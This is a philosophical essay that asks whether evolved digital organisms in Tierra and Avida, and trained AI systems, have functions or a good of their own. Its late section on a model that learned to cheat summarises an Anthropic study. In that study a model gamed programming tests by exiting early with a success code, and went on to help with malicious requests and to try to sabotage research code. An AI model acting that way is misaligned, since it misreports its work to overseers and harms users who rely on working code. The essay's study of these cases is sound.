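Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, connect this mutual dependence with the physics of systems that exist only while energy and matter flow through them. The heat of a candle flame, for example, vaporises the wax and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and the air currents it creates bring in oxygen and carry off waste. They call this circle *closure*, because the flame's activity is one of the conditions for its existence. They think closure also provides a standard that doesn't depend on an observer, since the flame must behave in a certain way or go out.

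They deny that the parts of a flame have functions, however, because everything in it contributes to a single pattern. A living cell makes several structures that do different jobs. Its membrane keeps chemicals at the right concentrations, while its DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. On the organisational account, a trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

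- The trait contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
- That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
- The system produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. People can live without sight, but the eyes meet the conditions too, because someone who goes blind has to find other ways to get around and get food. Oxygen meets the first condition but not the second, because the body doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call it useful but not functional.

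None of these conditions involves ancestors, so on this account a trait can have a function even if selection never favoured it. A trait that selection once favoured but that now does nothing has no present function.

### What a Tierran program does for itself

The computer does most of the work of keeping a Tierran program in existence. Ordinary memory chips lose their contents within a fraction of a second unless circuits keep restoring them, and the circuits restore working and broken programs alike. Tierra gives each program turns on the processor and stops other programs from writing over its code.

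Tierra does include one kind of decay, which is that bits in the soup flip at random. An 80-instruction program occupies 1/750 of the soup's 60,000 places, so at Ray's rate of one flip per 10,000 executed instructions, a flip hits it about once every 7.5 million instructions. If 375 programs share the processor equally, each can replicate about 24 times in that period. The ancestor has no code for repairing the damage, whereas a cell would soon die if it rebuilt its proteins so rarely.

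A program in Tierra can delay its death by avoiding errors, which move it closer to being killed by the reaper. Code that avoids errors therefore helps keep the program's memory protected, including the memory that holds that code. This is a causal circle, and it is the best candidate for self-maintenance in Tierra.

This circle still involves very little self-maintenance. In a library that discards books nobody borrows, a popular novel stays on the shelf because of what is printed in it, and the print survives because the novel stays on the shelf. Yet the novel does nothing to preserve its own paper, and it would be odd to say that being borrowed is good for it. Unlike a novel, a Tierran program executes instructions, but it too can only avoid removal while something else maintains it.

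The copying loop doesn't keep the program that contains it running. If the loop breaks, the program stays in memory and keeps getting turns until the reaper removes it, whereas an animal whose heart stops dies within minutes. The parent's loop put the program's instructions in place, and the program never has to remake them. Its parts have different jobs, such as measuring, copying and dividing, but these all contribute to making another program. The hyper-parasites come a little closer to self-maintenance, since they regularly restore the correct address and length in their registers, but this too is preparation for the next copy.

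### Self-maintenance across generations

Mossio and colleagues knew reproduction was a problem for their account, because an animal's reproductive organs don't keep that animal alive. They suggested these organs might help maintain a larger system, such as a line of descent or an ecosystem. The philosopher Craig Delancey had already criticised a similar proposal, partly because a species has no clear boundaries and is not obviously a system of the right kind.

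Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, point out that an individual animal replaces its material and changes its form as it develops. It remains one self-maintaining organisation because each stage passes its organisation to the next through a material connection. A parent and its offspring are connected in the same way, so they can count as two stages of one longer-lasting organisation. Semen then has a function because it helps to maintain the organisation that produced it.

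Although this version seems promising for programs, which are much better at copying themselves than at maintaining themselves, Saborido and colleagues require material continuity. They quote the philosopher James Griesemer, who says reproduction is "no mere transmission or copying of form". Reproduction in Tierra only copies form. The parent's instructions stay where they are while its loop sets another part of memory to match them.

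Saborido and colleagues base the material requirement on how living things maintain themselves. Even the copying of genes takes place inside a metabolism that keeps rebuilding decaying parts, and reproduction continues this rebuilding in a new body. This gives a reason for the requirement, which can look arbitrary because the matter that passes from an elephant to its calf at conception is a tiny part of either. Tierra's programs have no such rebuilding process to continue, and moving a few memory chips from parent to offspring would not give them one.

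Delancey's own solution allows more functions. He recognises two kinds, one for traits that help sustain themselves and another for traits that help produce new instances of themselves. Tierra's copying loop seems to have a function of the second kind, if a program is a complex enough system. This is a problem for claim (5), because the loop benefits a different program, if it benefits any. In Avida, about one division in nine even destroys the parent, because the offspring takes over the parent's cell.

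Animals also have traits that work against their bearers, such as apoptosis, the process by which a cell destroys itself. In *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, Holt (2020) argues that the account of Mossio and colleagues can't attribute functions to apoptotic traits and should be revised, following Delancey, to allow traits to work for the good of other systems of the same type. If she is right, a trait can have a function without serving its bearer's good, even in biology.

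### Viruses and flames

Viruses raise a similar difficulty. A virus outside a cell does nothing to maintain itself, and inside one it depends on the cell to make its parts. Godfrey-Smith has argued that some viruses reproduce by passing on form alone. Saborido and colleagues reply that only molecules or collections of molecules reproduce this way, not self-maintaining organisations. They add that a world containing only such replicators would have no functions.

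That reply faces a serious problem if the account is supposed to cover every biological function. Biologists say that the proteins on a virus's surface are for getting into cells, and selection explains why the proteins are there. Tierra's parasites depend on a host's loop much as a virus depends on a cell. Anyone who accepts functions in viruses therefore has little reason to reject them in the parasites just because the parasites don't maintain themselves.

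It is much easier to accept that a virus has no good of its own than that its parts have no functions, because between infections it has no activity that could go well or badly. The organisational account may therefore be too narrow about function but right about what a thing needs in order to have a good.

Flames raise the opposite worry, that the account attributes a good to too many things. Under the third condition, a flame's parts have no functions, but the argument that closure provides a standard still applies to the flame as a whole. If depending on its own activity were enough to give something a good, a draught would be bad for a candle flame. Mossio and colleagues can avoid this result by saying that a good, like a function, requires distinct parts with different jobs, but they would have to explain why the number of jobs affects whether anything can be good for the system.

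Justin Garson, another philosopher, objects more broadly that closure can be found in many simple systems that don't seem to be alive. *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* answers that the theory is better understood as a general model than as a definition. This may protect the theory's usefulness in biology, but a model that deliberately covers many kinds of system can't settle by itself which of them have a good of their own. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, accept that simple self-organising systems remain controversial but consider closure outside biology "highly unlikely".

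Self-maintenance therefore seems more plausibly necessary for having a good than sufficient for it. That is enough to count against claim (5), because evolved programs do little to maintain themselves.

### Boden on metabolism

Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, reaches a similar result by asking what living things do with energy. She distinguishes three senses of "metabolism".

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist. Digital organisms meet this condition, as Langton and Ray pointed out, because they vanish when somebody unplugs the computer.

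In a stronger sense, each individual has its own supply of energy, which it uses up in its behaviour. Boden says that programs only simulate this. In the computer game *Creatures*, animals called norns have a simplified body chemistry with 255 numbered chemicals, but no actual glucose. By contrast, the robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950 used up the charge in their batteries and returned to recharge them. Avida is a harder case than the norns because its processor time doesn't stand for some other resource, and a program that receives more of it actually executes more instructions. But the programs can't store this time for later, and the electricity goes to the computer as a whole.

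The strongest sense of metabolism is the one biologists normally use. A living thing uses energy to act and to build and maintain its own body, so it must make new molecules, store and release energy, and deal with waste. No digital organism does this. Boden considers metabolism in this sense essential to life and concludes that strong artificial life is impossible.

She anticipates the objection that biologists could drop metabolism from the list of vital properties, since some have been willing to add evolution to it. She replies that evolution has a claim to be on the list because it explains so much, whereas nothing in biology counts against keeping metabolism. The only motive for weakening the metabolism requirement to mere dependence on energy is a prior belief that life is a matter of abstract organisation, which is the point in dispute.

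Boden's conclusion is about life, and something might have a good without being alive. According to Saborido and colleagues, the philosopher Peter McLaughlin allows this. He thinks organisms have a good because they reproduce themselves, in a sense that includes renewing their own parts, and that a non-organic system that did the same would also have a good. Holt objects, as Searle would, that McLaughlin relies on the value judgement that persisting is the only good for such systems.

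Metabolism is still relevant to claim (5) because it gives an organism something to lose. An animal without food uses up its reserves and begins to break down. A Tierran program without processor time stays as it was, and if Ray stopped the computer's clock for a year, the program could resume from the same instruction. Boden doesn't think an interruption in metabolism always rules out life, since a frozen spore may stop metabolising altogether and revive. But unlike the program, which never has to maintain itself, the spore has to do so again once it thaws or it will die.

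Programmers could build systems in which this was less true. Boden describes a simulation that Milan Zeleny published in 1977, in which simple units join to form a closed membrane. The links in the membrane sometimes disintegrate, and the system repairs the gap with new links made inside. Zeleny was modelling the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of self-producing systems. All three denied that this was life, because the process doesn't take place in physical space.

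On the organisational account, a program that repaired its own code would have a much better claim to a good of its own than anything that evolved in Tierra or Avida. Suppose Tierra erased every instruction, including the ones that do the rewriting, after a few thousand steps unless the program rewrote it. The program would then be restoring real states of memory, although the computer would still supply all the energy.

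### Survival as a value

Bedau thinks something happens for a purpose only if it happens because it is good in some way. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, recounts Bedau's example of a lifeless world in which crystals undergo natural selection. Some crystals persist and multiply because of their features, but Bedau judges that nothing in that world has a function. If he is right, premise (3) is false as it stands, because selection alone isn't enough to give something a function. Defenders of the selected-effects account can answer that the crystals' features do have functions, even though nothing is good for a crystal.

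Bedau and Packard likewise count a wave of gene use as purposive only if persistence has value. They equate the strategic bugs' welfare with surviving and reproducing, leaving out pleasure and the satisfaction of desires to keep the model simple. They admit that they have no theory of value broad enough for every system their measure applies to. One such system is the scientific literature, where an article's "use" is the number of times others cite it. A famous article would produce a long wave, but its citations would benefit its author, if anyone, rather than the article.

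If a program's welfare consists only of survival and reproduction, claim (5) follows almost immediately for Tierra, since the parasite's call gets the parasite copied. But the crystals survive and multiply too. Bedau can't say both that surviving and multiplying are enough for welfare and that nothing in the crystals' world happens because it is good. His criterion is more plausible as an account of what benefits a thing that already has a welfare, which leaves open which things have one.

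In *Four puzzles about life*, Bedau distinguishes a clam repairing its cracked shell, which serves its own goals, at least to survive and more generally to flourish, from a thermostat, which serves only the goals of the people using it. He identifies life primarily with an evolving system's continual production of new kinds of adaptation, such as in an arms race. On this view, even a population of clay crystals could deserve to be called living, and a computer simulation can create real life. The sequence of parasites, resistant hosts and hyper-parasites seems to be this kind of process while it lasts.

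But this theory locates life mainly in populations. It counts an individual as alive because such a process explains the individual's existence in the right way, which is how Bedau accounts for sterile mules. That may be a good reason to call a mule alive, but it doesn't explain why a broken leg is bad for the mule or why a failed call would be bad for a parasite.

### Holm and Basl on interests

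Many environmental ethicists believe that trees and other organisms without feelings have interests that deserve moral consideration, while artefacts do not, so they have a practical reason to ask which things have a good. One of them, Gary Varner, bases these interests on the history of selection. On this kind of account, it is in a tree's interest for its leaves to do what leaves were selected for doing.

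Holm (2012), in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, objects that on Varner's account, an organism built from scratch in a laboratory would have no interests because it has no history of natural selection. He prefers to base interests on self-maintenance, which covers both built and evolved organisms but still excludes ordinary artefacts. This also prevents any conflict between what a part is supposed to do and what is in the organism's interest.

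One of Nguyen's examples supports Holm on the first point. An expert who builds simple cells hits her head and comes to believe, mistakenly, that the part that runs a cell's metabolism stores its information. She still remembers how to assemble the molecules, so she builds a working cell. The part keeps the cell alive, although nobody intended it to and selection never favoured it. We would naturally say that the part does something for the cell.

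Basl (2012), in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology*, replied to Holm in defence of accounts based on history. With Ronald Sandler, he also concluded that a history of selection is enough for genuine teleology, as Nguyen reports. The two approaches give opposite answers for evolved programs:

| | Interests based on selection history | Interests based on self-maintenance |
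|---|---|---|
| A wild animal | Yes | Yes |
| A living cell newly built in a laboratory | None of its own | Yes |
| Ray's handwritten ancestor | None of its own | No |
| A parasite that evolved in Tierra | Yes | No |

The historical approach implies that the parasite's functions serve its own good, which is surprising for an ethical theory meant to separate trees from artefacts. Someone who accepts the approach could add that only living things have interests, but would then need an account of life. Boden's account would exclude the parasite, while Bedau's might include it.

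The conflict that Holm wants to avoid also arises in Avida. If the experimenters stop rewarding EQU, the code for it keeps its selected function for a while, but performing EQU now uses processor time without benefiting the program. If a program's interests followed its selected functions, performing EQU would still be in its interest. Counting only very recent selection would shorten the conflict but not remove it.

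Selection favours whatever leaves more copies. In most animals this overlaps a great deal with staying alive and healthy, because an animal has to survive long enough to breed. The overlap makes it easy to treat a selected function as a benefit. In Tierra and Avida, the computer does nearly everything needed to keep an organism in existence, so there is little left for selected functions to do except get it copied. The parasite's call can therefore have the function of getting the parasite copied without making it any better off.

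## What follows for AI systems produced by training

Modern AI systems acquire their abilities through training instead of having them programmed line by line. A neural network contains a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn inputs into outputs, and a training program adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Developers choose the data and the scoring method, but seldom what any particular weight will do. A part of a trained network may therefore be useful without anyone having planned it, like the instruction that stored a NAND result in an evolved EQU program. Whether the part has a function for the same reason depends on how closely training resembles the evolution that produced the program.

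### Copying, populations and scores

In Avida, thousands of programs copy themselves at once, and copying errors occur whether or not they would be useful. Some recent AI systems keep much of this arrangement. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, solves problems by evolving programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model (a network trained to continue text) rewrites some of the better programs, and separate code runs and scores each new program. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that the model's edits turn a parent program into a child, and that a database ranks the resulting programs and deletes some when it is full.

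Code can therefore spread in AlphaEvolve because of what it did in earlier programs, as premise (2) requires. If a line of code raises the score, the system is more likely to keep the programs that contain it and to use them as parents. But the line's function is about as borrowed as the function of the Holstein's milk yield, because the people who run the search want a better solution and wrote the scoring code to get one.

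The programs in the Darwin Gödel Machine (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025) are coding agents, which use a language model to write software. An agent produces a new one by modifying its own code, which brings the system closer to Avida. But a separate procedure maintains the archive of agents and chooses which ones become parents, and the agents cannot change that procedure.

In both systems, a language model suggests the changes, having learned from human code which changes are likely to work. Selection is still possible, just as a breeder could choose among calves whose genes somebody had edited. But the quality of the suggestions matters. If the model's first suggestion always worked and the system never discarded anything, selection would play no part in producing the new code. Any function the code had would come from whoever or whatever produced it for the job.

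Most training involves no copying. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. In gradient descent on a fixed dataset, the training program compares a network's outputs with the right answers and calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning on a neural network usually relies on gradients too, but the system has to try an action before it can receive a reward for it.

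| Process | Copying | Population | Variation | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avida | Programs copy themselves | Thousands of programs | Random errors | Success in replicating, which the experimenter's rewards can affect |
| AlphaEvolve | The system makes edited copies | A database of programs | A language model's edits | A score from code that people wrote |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents make modified copies of their own code | An archive of agents | The agents' own edits | A fixed procedure for choosing and keeping agents |
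| Reinforcement learning | None needed | One learner with several possible actions | Trying different actions | Reward |
| Gradient descent on a fixed dataset | None needed | One network | A calculated change to the weights | Error on the data |

### Reinforcement learning and the replicator equation

For one simple kind of reinforcement learning, the comparison with selection is mathematically exact. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the derivation, which begins with a rule that Cross proposed in 1973. A learner takes action *i* with probability pᵢ. If it takes action *j* and receives a reward r between 0 and 1, then

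- the probability of *j* rises by r(1 − pⱼ), and
- the probability of every other action *i* falls by r pᵢ.

The learner takes action *i* itself with probability pᵢ, which raises pᵢ by rᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on average, where rᵢ is the average reward for that action. It takes some other action *j* with probability pⱼ, which lowers pᵢ by rⱼpᵢ on average. Adding up these possibilities gives the expected change:

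E[Δpᵢ] = pᵢrᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ Σ pⱼrⱼ (summing over every *j* other than *i*) = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Here r̄ is the average reward over the actions, each weighted by its probability. Suppose there are two actions, each with probability 0.5, and the first always earns 1 while the second always earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the expected change in the first action's probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Half the time, the learner tries the first action and its probability rises from 0.5 to 1. The other half, it tries the second action, earns nothing, and the probabilities stay the same.

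The same expression appears in the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing types in a population. The share xᵢ of type *i* grows at the rate xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where fᵢ is the type's fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) gives conditions under which a learning process approaches the replicator equation as its steps become very small. Bloembergen and colleagues checked this result by simulating pairs of Cross learners with steps a thousandth of the usual size. In three simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the learners' probabilities followed the paths predicted by the equation.

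The shared equation is good evidence that reward affects actions as fitness affects types, but it does not mean that the learner contains a population. In a group of 1,000 programs, a share of 0.5 means 500 programs, each with its own ancestors, whereas a probability of 0.5 in the learner is a property of a single system. Heat spreading along a bar and dye spreading through still water also obey the same equation, even though heat and dye are different kinds of thing.

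The result also covers learners much simpler than language models. A Cross learner stores a separate probability for each action, whereas a network uses the same weights for many outputs, so rewarding one output can change others. For Q-learning, a more widely used method, Bloembergen and colleagues report an equation that combines the selection term with an exploration term that acts like mutation. Such results make it reasonable to ask whether the selected-effects account needs populations of copies.

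### Garson's generalised account

Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, argues that a trait need not be copied to have a function. On his account, a trait can also get its function from an activity that helped it last longer than its rivals. Neurons don't have offspring, but some survive in the brain while others die, and their connections may explain the difference. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one. Garson holds that this kind of trial-and-error learning gives the cry a new function.

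If persistence alone were enough for having a function, far too many things would have functions. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson first replied that selection takes place in a population whose members affect one another's prospects, and rocks lying apart on a beach don't do this. His critics then pointed to rocks grinding against each other in a tumbler. He now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to draw on a common resource, so that one member's use of it affects what the others can use. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet this requirement because they don't use up any resource.

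Cross's learner seems to meet this condition. It can take only one action at a time, so its dispositions to act compete for a limited number of turns, and a disposition that earns more reward gets more turns. On Garson's account, taking the rewarded action can therefore have the function of earning reward, even though the learner has never copied anything.

### The missing population in gradient descent

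Gradient descent on a single network is harder to fit into this account. Suppose a network has one weight, w, which multiplies its input. The data contain one example, with an input of 1 and a right answer of 3, and the error is the square of the difference between the network's output and the right answer. If w is 1, the error is 4 and its slope is −4. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope from w raises it to 1.4, and the error falls to 2.56. The training program used the slope to determine which direction would reduce the error, and no rival network with a weight of 0.6 did worse and disappeared.

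*A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) shows that Cross's rule is equivalent to climbing the gradient of expected reward, except that it weights each action's change by the action's current probability. An action with probability zero therefore stays at zero, just as a type with no members cannot spread. Plain gradient ascent lacks this weighting and assumes that the payoffs are already known, so it can raise the probability of an action that the learner has never taken. It can therefore favour an action for the reward it would earn, whereas selection favours a trait for effects it has already had.

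One reply is that the rivals are the other networks that training might have produced, but a network that never existed can't use up a resource or lose a competition. Another is that the successive versions of the network form a line of descent, since each keeps most of the last. If overwriting a number with a slightly different one counts as copying, these versions may satisfy Millikan's rough conditions, but they would not satisfy Neander's definition, which requires competitors.

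A better reply treats the parts of a single network as the population. Suppose two parts of a language model could each learn to predict that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is". Once one part reliably produces the right answer, little error remains on that sentence, so training does little to strengthen the other. The remaining error then acts as roughly the kind of common resource Garson describes. This reply also reduces the worry that training adjusts a part because of what it would do. The first tiny adjustment is based on an effect the part does not yet have, but later adjustments depend on what the part already contributes, and training preserves or strengthens it accordingly.

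It is hard to identify the individuals in a neural network. Tierra protects each program's memory from the other programs, whereas the parts of a network overlap and share weights, and one can divide the same network in several ways. Garson's account may well give functions to some parts of networks trained by gradient descent, but anyone who claims that a part has a function would have to show that the part had competitors and outlasted them because of its effect.

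Garson discusses Brandon Conley's more conservative way to give learned traits functions. Conley keeps the requirement of copying and relies on Millikan's derived functions. In his view, a brain connection that survives pruning has a function because the pruning mechanism has the function of producing connections like it. Garson replies that requiring copies doesn't exclude trivial cases either. He cites an imaginary machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into its gaps. Smooth bearings multiply because they fall in more often, but their smoothness has no function.

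For brains, both of these views can give the connection a function that doesn't come from anybody's intentions, so the choice between them affects the explanation more than the result. For neural networks, it affects the result too. The mechanism that prunes a brain got its function from natural selection, while a training program got its function from engineers. On Conley's proposal, everything a network learns would therefore have a borrowed function. Popa would welcome this, and notes that Garson himself treats artefacts separately. Garson says that beaver dams have functions because beavers design, build and use them, and that they don't get those functions the way features of organisms do. But a trained network is an artefact whose parts nobody designed individually, so his account of dams doesn't clearly apply to it.

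### Shea's task functions

The philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of functions does not require a population. His *task functions* belong to what a whole system does. For an outcome to count as one, the system must produce it robustly, in response to different inputs and in a range of circumstances, and some process must have stabilised the system's tendency to produce it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists three such processes: natural selection, contribution to the persistence of an individual, and learning from feedback. Shea also allows for deliberate design, but sets it aside when explaining where representation comes from, because design already depends on what the designer had in mind.

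Learning from feedback can stabilise a tendency whatever the feedback is. A volunteer in an experiment may learn to press one key when a certain picture appears because doing so earns points. Earning points explains why the volunteer now has this tendency, whether or not it ever helped anyone to survive. The robustness condition does exclude some systems, such as a ball that shakes itself constantly. The ball may reach the bottom of a crater from many starting places, but it doesn't respond to where it is.

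In pre-training, a language model first learns to supply the missing part of a text. It does this for an enormous variety of texts, and its errors change its later behaviour, so producing likely continuations is plausibly a task function. Many models are then fine-tuned to give answers that people prefer, which may add the task function of producing such answers. An individual weight has no task function on this account, although it may help explain how the model performs one.

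On Shea's account, trained systems can fairly easily have observer-independent functions. The account does not settle whether those functions are original or borrowed, since an experimenter who offers points for pressing a key may do so in order to get the key pressed. This question, which premise (4) concerns, arises for training much as it does for Avida's table of rewards.

### What language models' states are for

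Philosophers have mostly discussed the functions of language models to find out what the models' internal states represent. Many rely on *teleosemantics*, the view that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies, so on this view the states represent such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection, in which weights change under pressure to reduce error much as traits change under natural selection. They also argue that the finished weights encode the functions for which the model was selected.

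Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments for a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Fine-tuning on people's preferences can give a model functions that involve the world, for instance if people prefer true answers. Pre-training alone may also select for states that carry information about the world, though only in limited domains. Board games are a good candidate, because a model that learns to continue lists of moves will do better if some of its states track where the pieces are.

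Others doubt that training enables language models to represent the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that these models have serious trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. It concludes that a pre-trained model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of the model's answers. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that teleosemantics earned its credibility from animals without language, which evolution selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing. In his view, it loses its explanatory power when the selection is for adequate language.

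These critics have a strong case where both descriptions fit all the training data. If a state is active whenever a text is about grapefruit, training may equally have favoured it for tracking the fruit or for tracking the word and the words that usually appear near it. The exact function of the parasite's call was unclear for the same reason. But this dispute is about which function a state has, since a state that training favoured for tracking patterns of words would still have a function on the selected-effects account.

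*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) raises a different challenge, arguing for functions based on what people want from a system. An AI system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if training only rewarded it for predicting words. Each component's function is then its contribution to the system's performance.

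Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks lack functions derived from intentions, because engineers have no beliefs about what those components do. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so the paper concludes that the minerals had the function of forming them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly bases the meaning of a model's outputs on the intentions behind its design.

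Deployment functions suit researchers who study why a network fails at the job people give it. They also allow a component to malfunction, which Cummins's definition does not. But they are borrowed functions by definition, and some depend on present use, like Searle's paperweight. If a company started using a question-answering chatbot to write fiction, the functions of its components could change without any change to its weights. A component could have both a deployment function and a function from its training, so the argument for deployment functions is about which kind is more useful for understanding AI systems.

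### A model that learned to cheat

The accounts disagree most clearly when training rewards something the developers did not want. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on programming tasks from the company's real training environments. They chose tasks they knew a model could cheat on, and gave the model information beforehand about ways to cheat. One way was to make the program exit early with the code that signals success, so that the testing system recorded a pass even though the program had not solved the problem. The model learned to cheat in such ways because cheating earned reward.

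On Garson's account, exiting early has the function of getting the testing system to record a pass, assuming that this tendency displaced others because it got passes recorded. By that standard, it is working as it should. The answer is similar on Shea's account if the model secures passes across many tasks and adapts to their details. On the causal-role account, its function depends on which capacity one wants to explain, since exiting early contributes to earning reward but not to solving the problem. On the organisational account, it has no function because it does nothing to maintain the network.

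The same behaviour is a failure by the standard of deployment functions, since people use the model to write programs that work. These verdicts are compatible. Garson accepts that one trait can have conflicting functions from different processes, and gives the example of the brain's reward system, which evolved to pursue things like food but can learn to pursue cocaine instead.

It is less clear whether the function that training gave to early exits is borrowed. The developers who wrote the tests wanted a pass to indicate a working program, and had no use for a false pass. Sims's falling creatures similarly met his criterion without doing what he hoped for. But the researchers in this experiment picked the tasks to study cheating, so they did intend something like this result. If the same habit arose by accident in ordinary training, nobody would have wanted its effect, and the case for calling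 the function original would be stronger.

The model also misbehaved in ways the researchers had not trained, such as cooperating with malicious requests and trying to sabotage a research project's code. If these tendencies appeared only because they accompanied cheating, they have no function on the selected-effects account, just as the noise a heart makes has none. They may still be the most dangerous thing about the model. What a trait was selected for is therefore a poor guide to what else a system with that trait will do.

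### Functions and desires

A heart has the function of pumping blood without wanting to pump it. Cross's learner shows that a system that learns can also have a function without aiming at it. When the learner has two actions to choose from, its entire state is the probability of taking the first. After training, taking the first action may have the function of earning reward, but the learner cannot be aiming at reward, because nothing in it represents reward.

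Having a goal in a stronger sense requires an internal state that represents an outcome and helps to select the means of reaching it. If a model cheats on tests by exiting early, researchers could look for signs of such a state by changing the tests so that exiting early no longer produces a pass. A model with a mere habit would keep exiting early, while a model that represented passing as a goal might look for another way to pass. Looking for another way would still not show whether the model desired to pass or only used a representation of passing to choose what to do.

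Another result from the Anthropic experiment suggests that the selected function of cheating reveals little about how a model behaves in other situations. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not develop. Exiting early would have had the same selected function with or without that instruction, so its function does not explain why the resulting models behaved so differently elsewhere.

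The word "reward" can also make a function look like a benefit. An animal uses the food it finds to stay alive, whereas the reward in training is a number that a program uses to calculate changes to the network's weights. A higher reward does not in itself make the network better off, and on the view that a good requires self-maintenance, the network may have no good of its own to promote. If some networks can suffer or enjoy things, they have a welfare, but showing this would require evidence about suffering and enjoyment, since a network could have all the functions described here without either.
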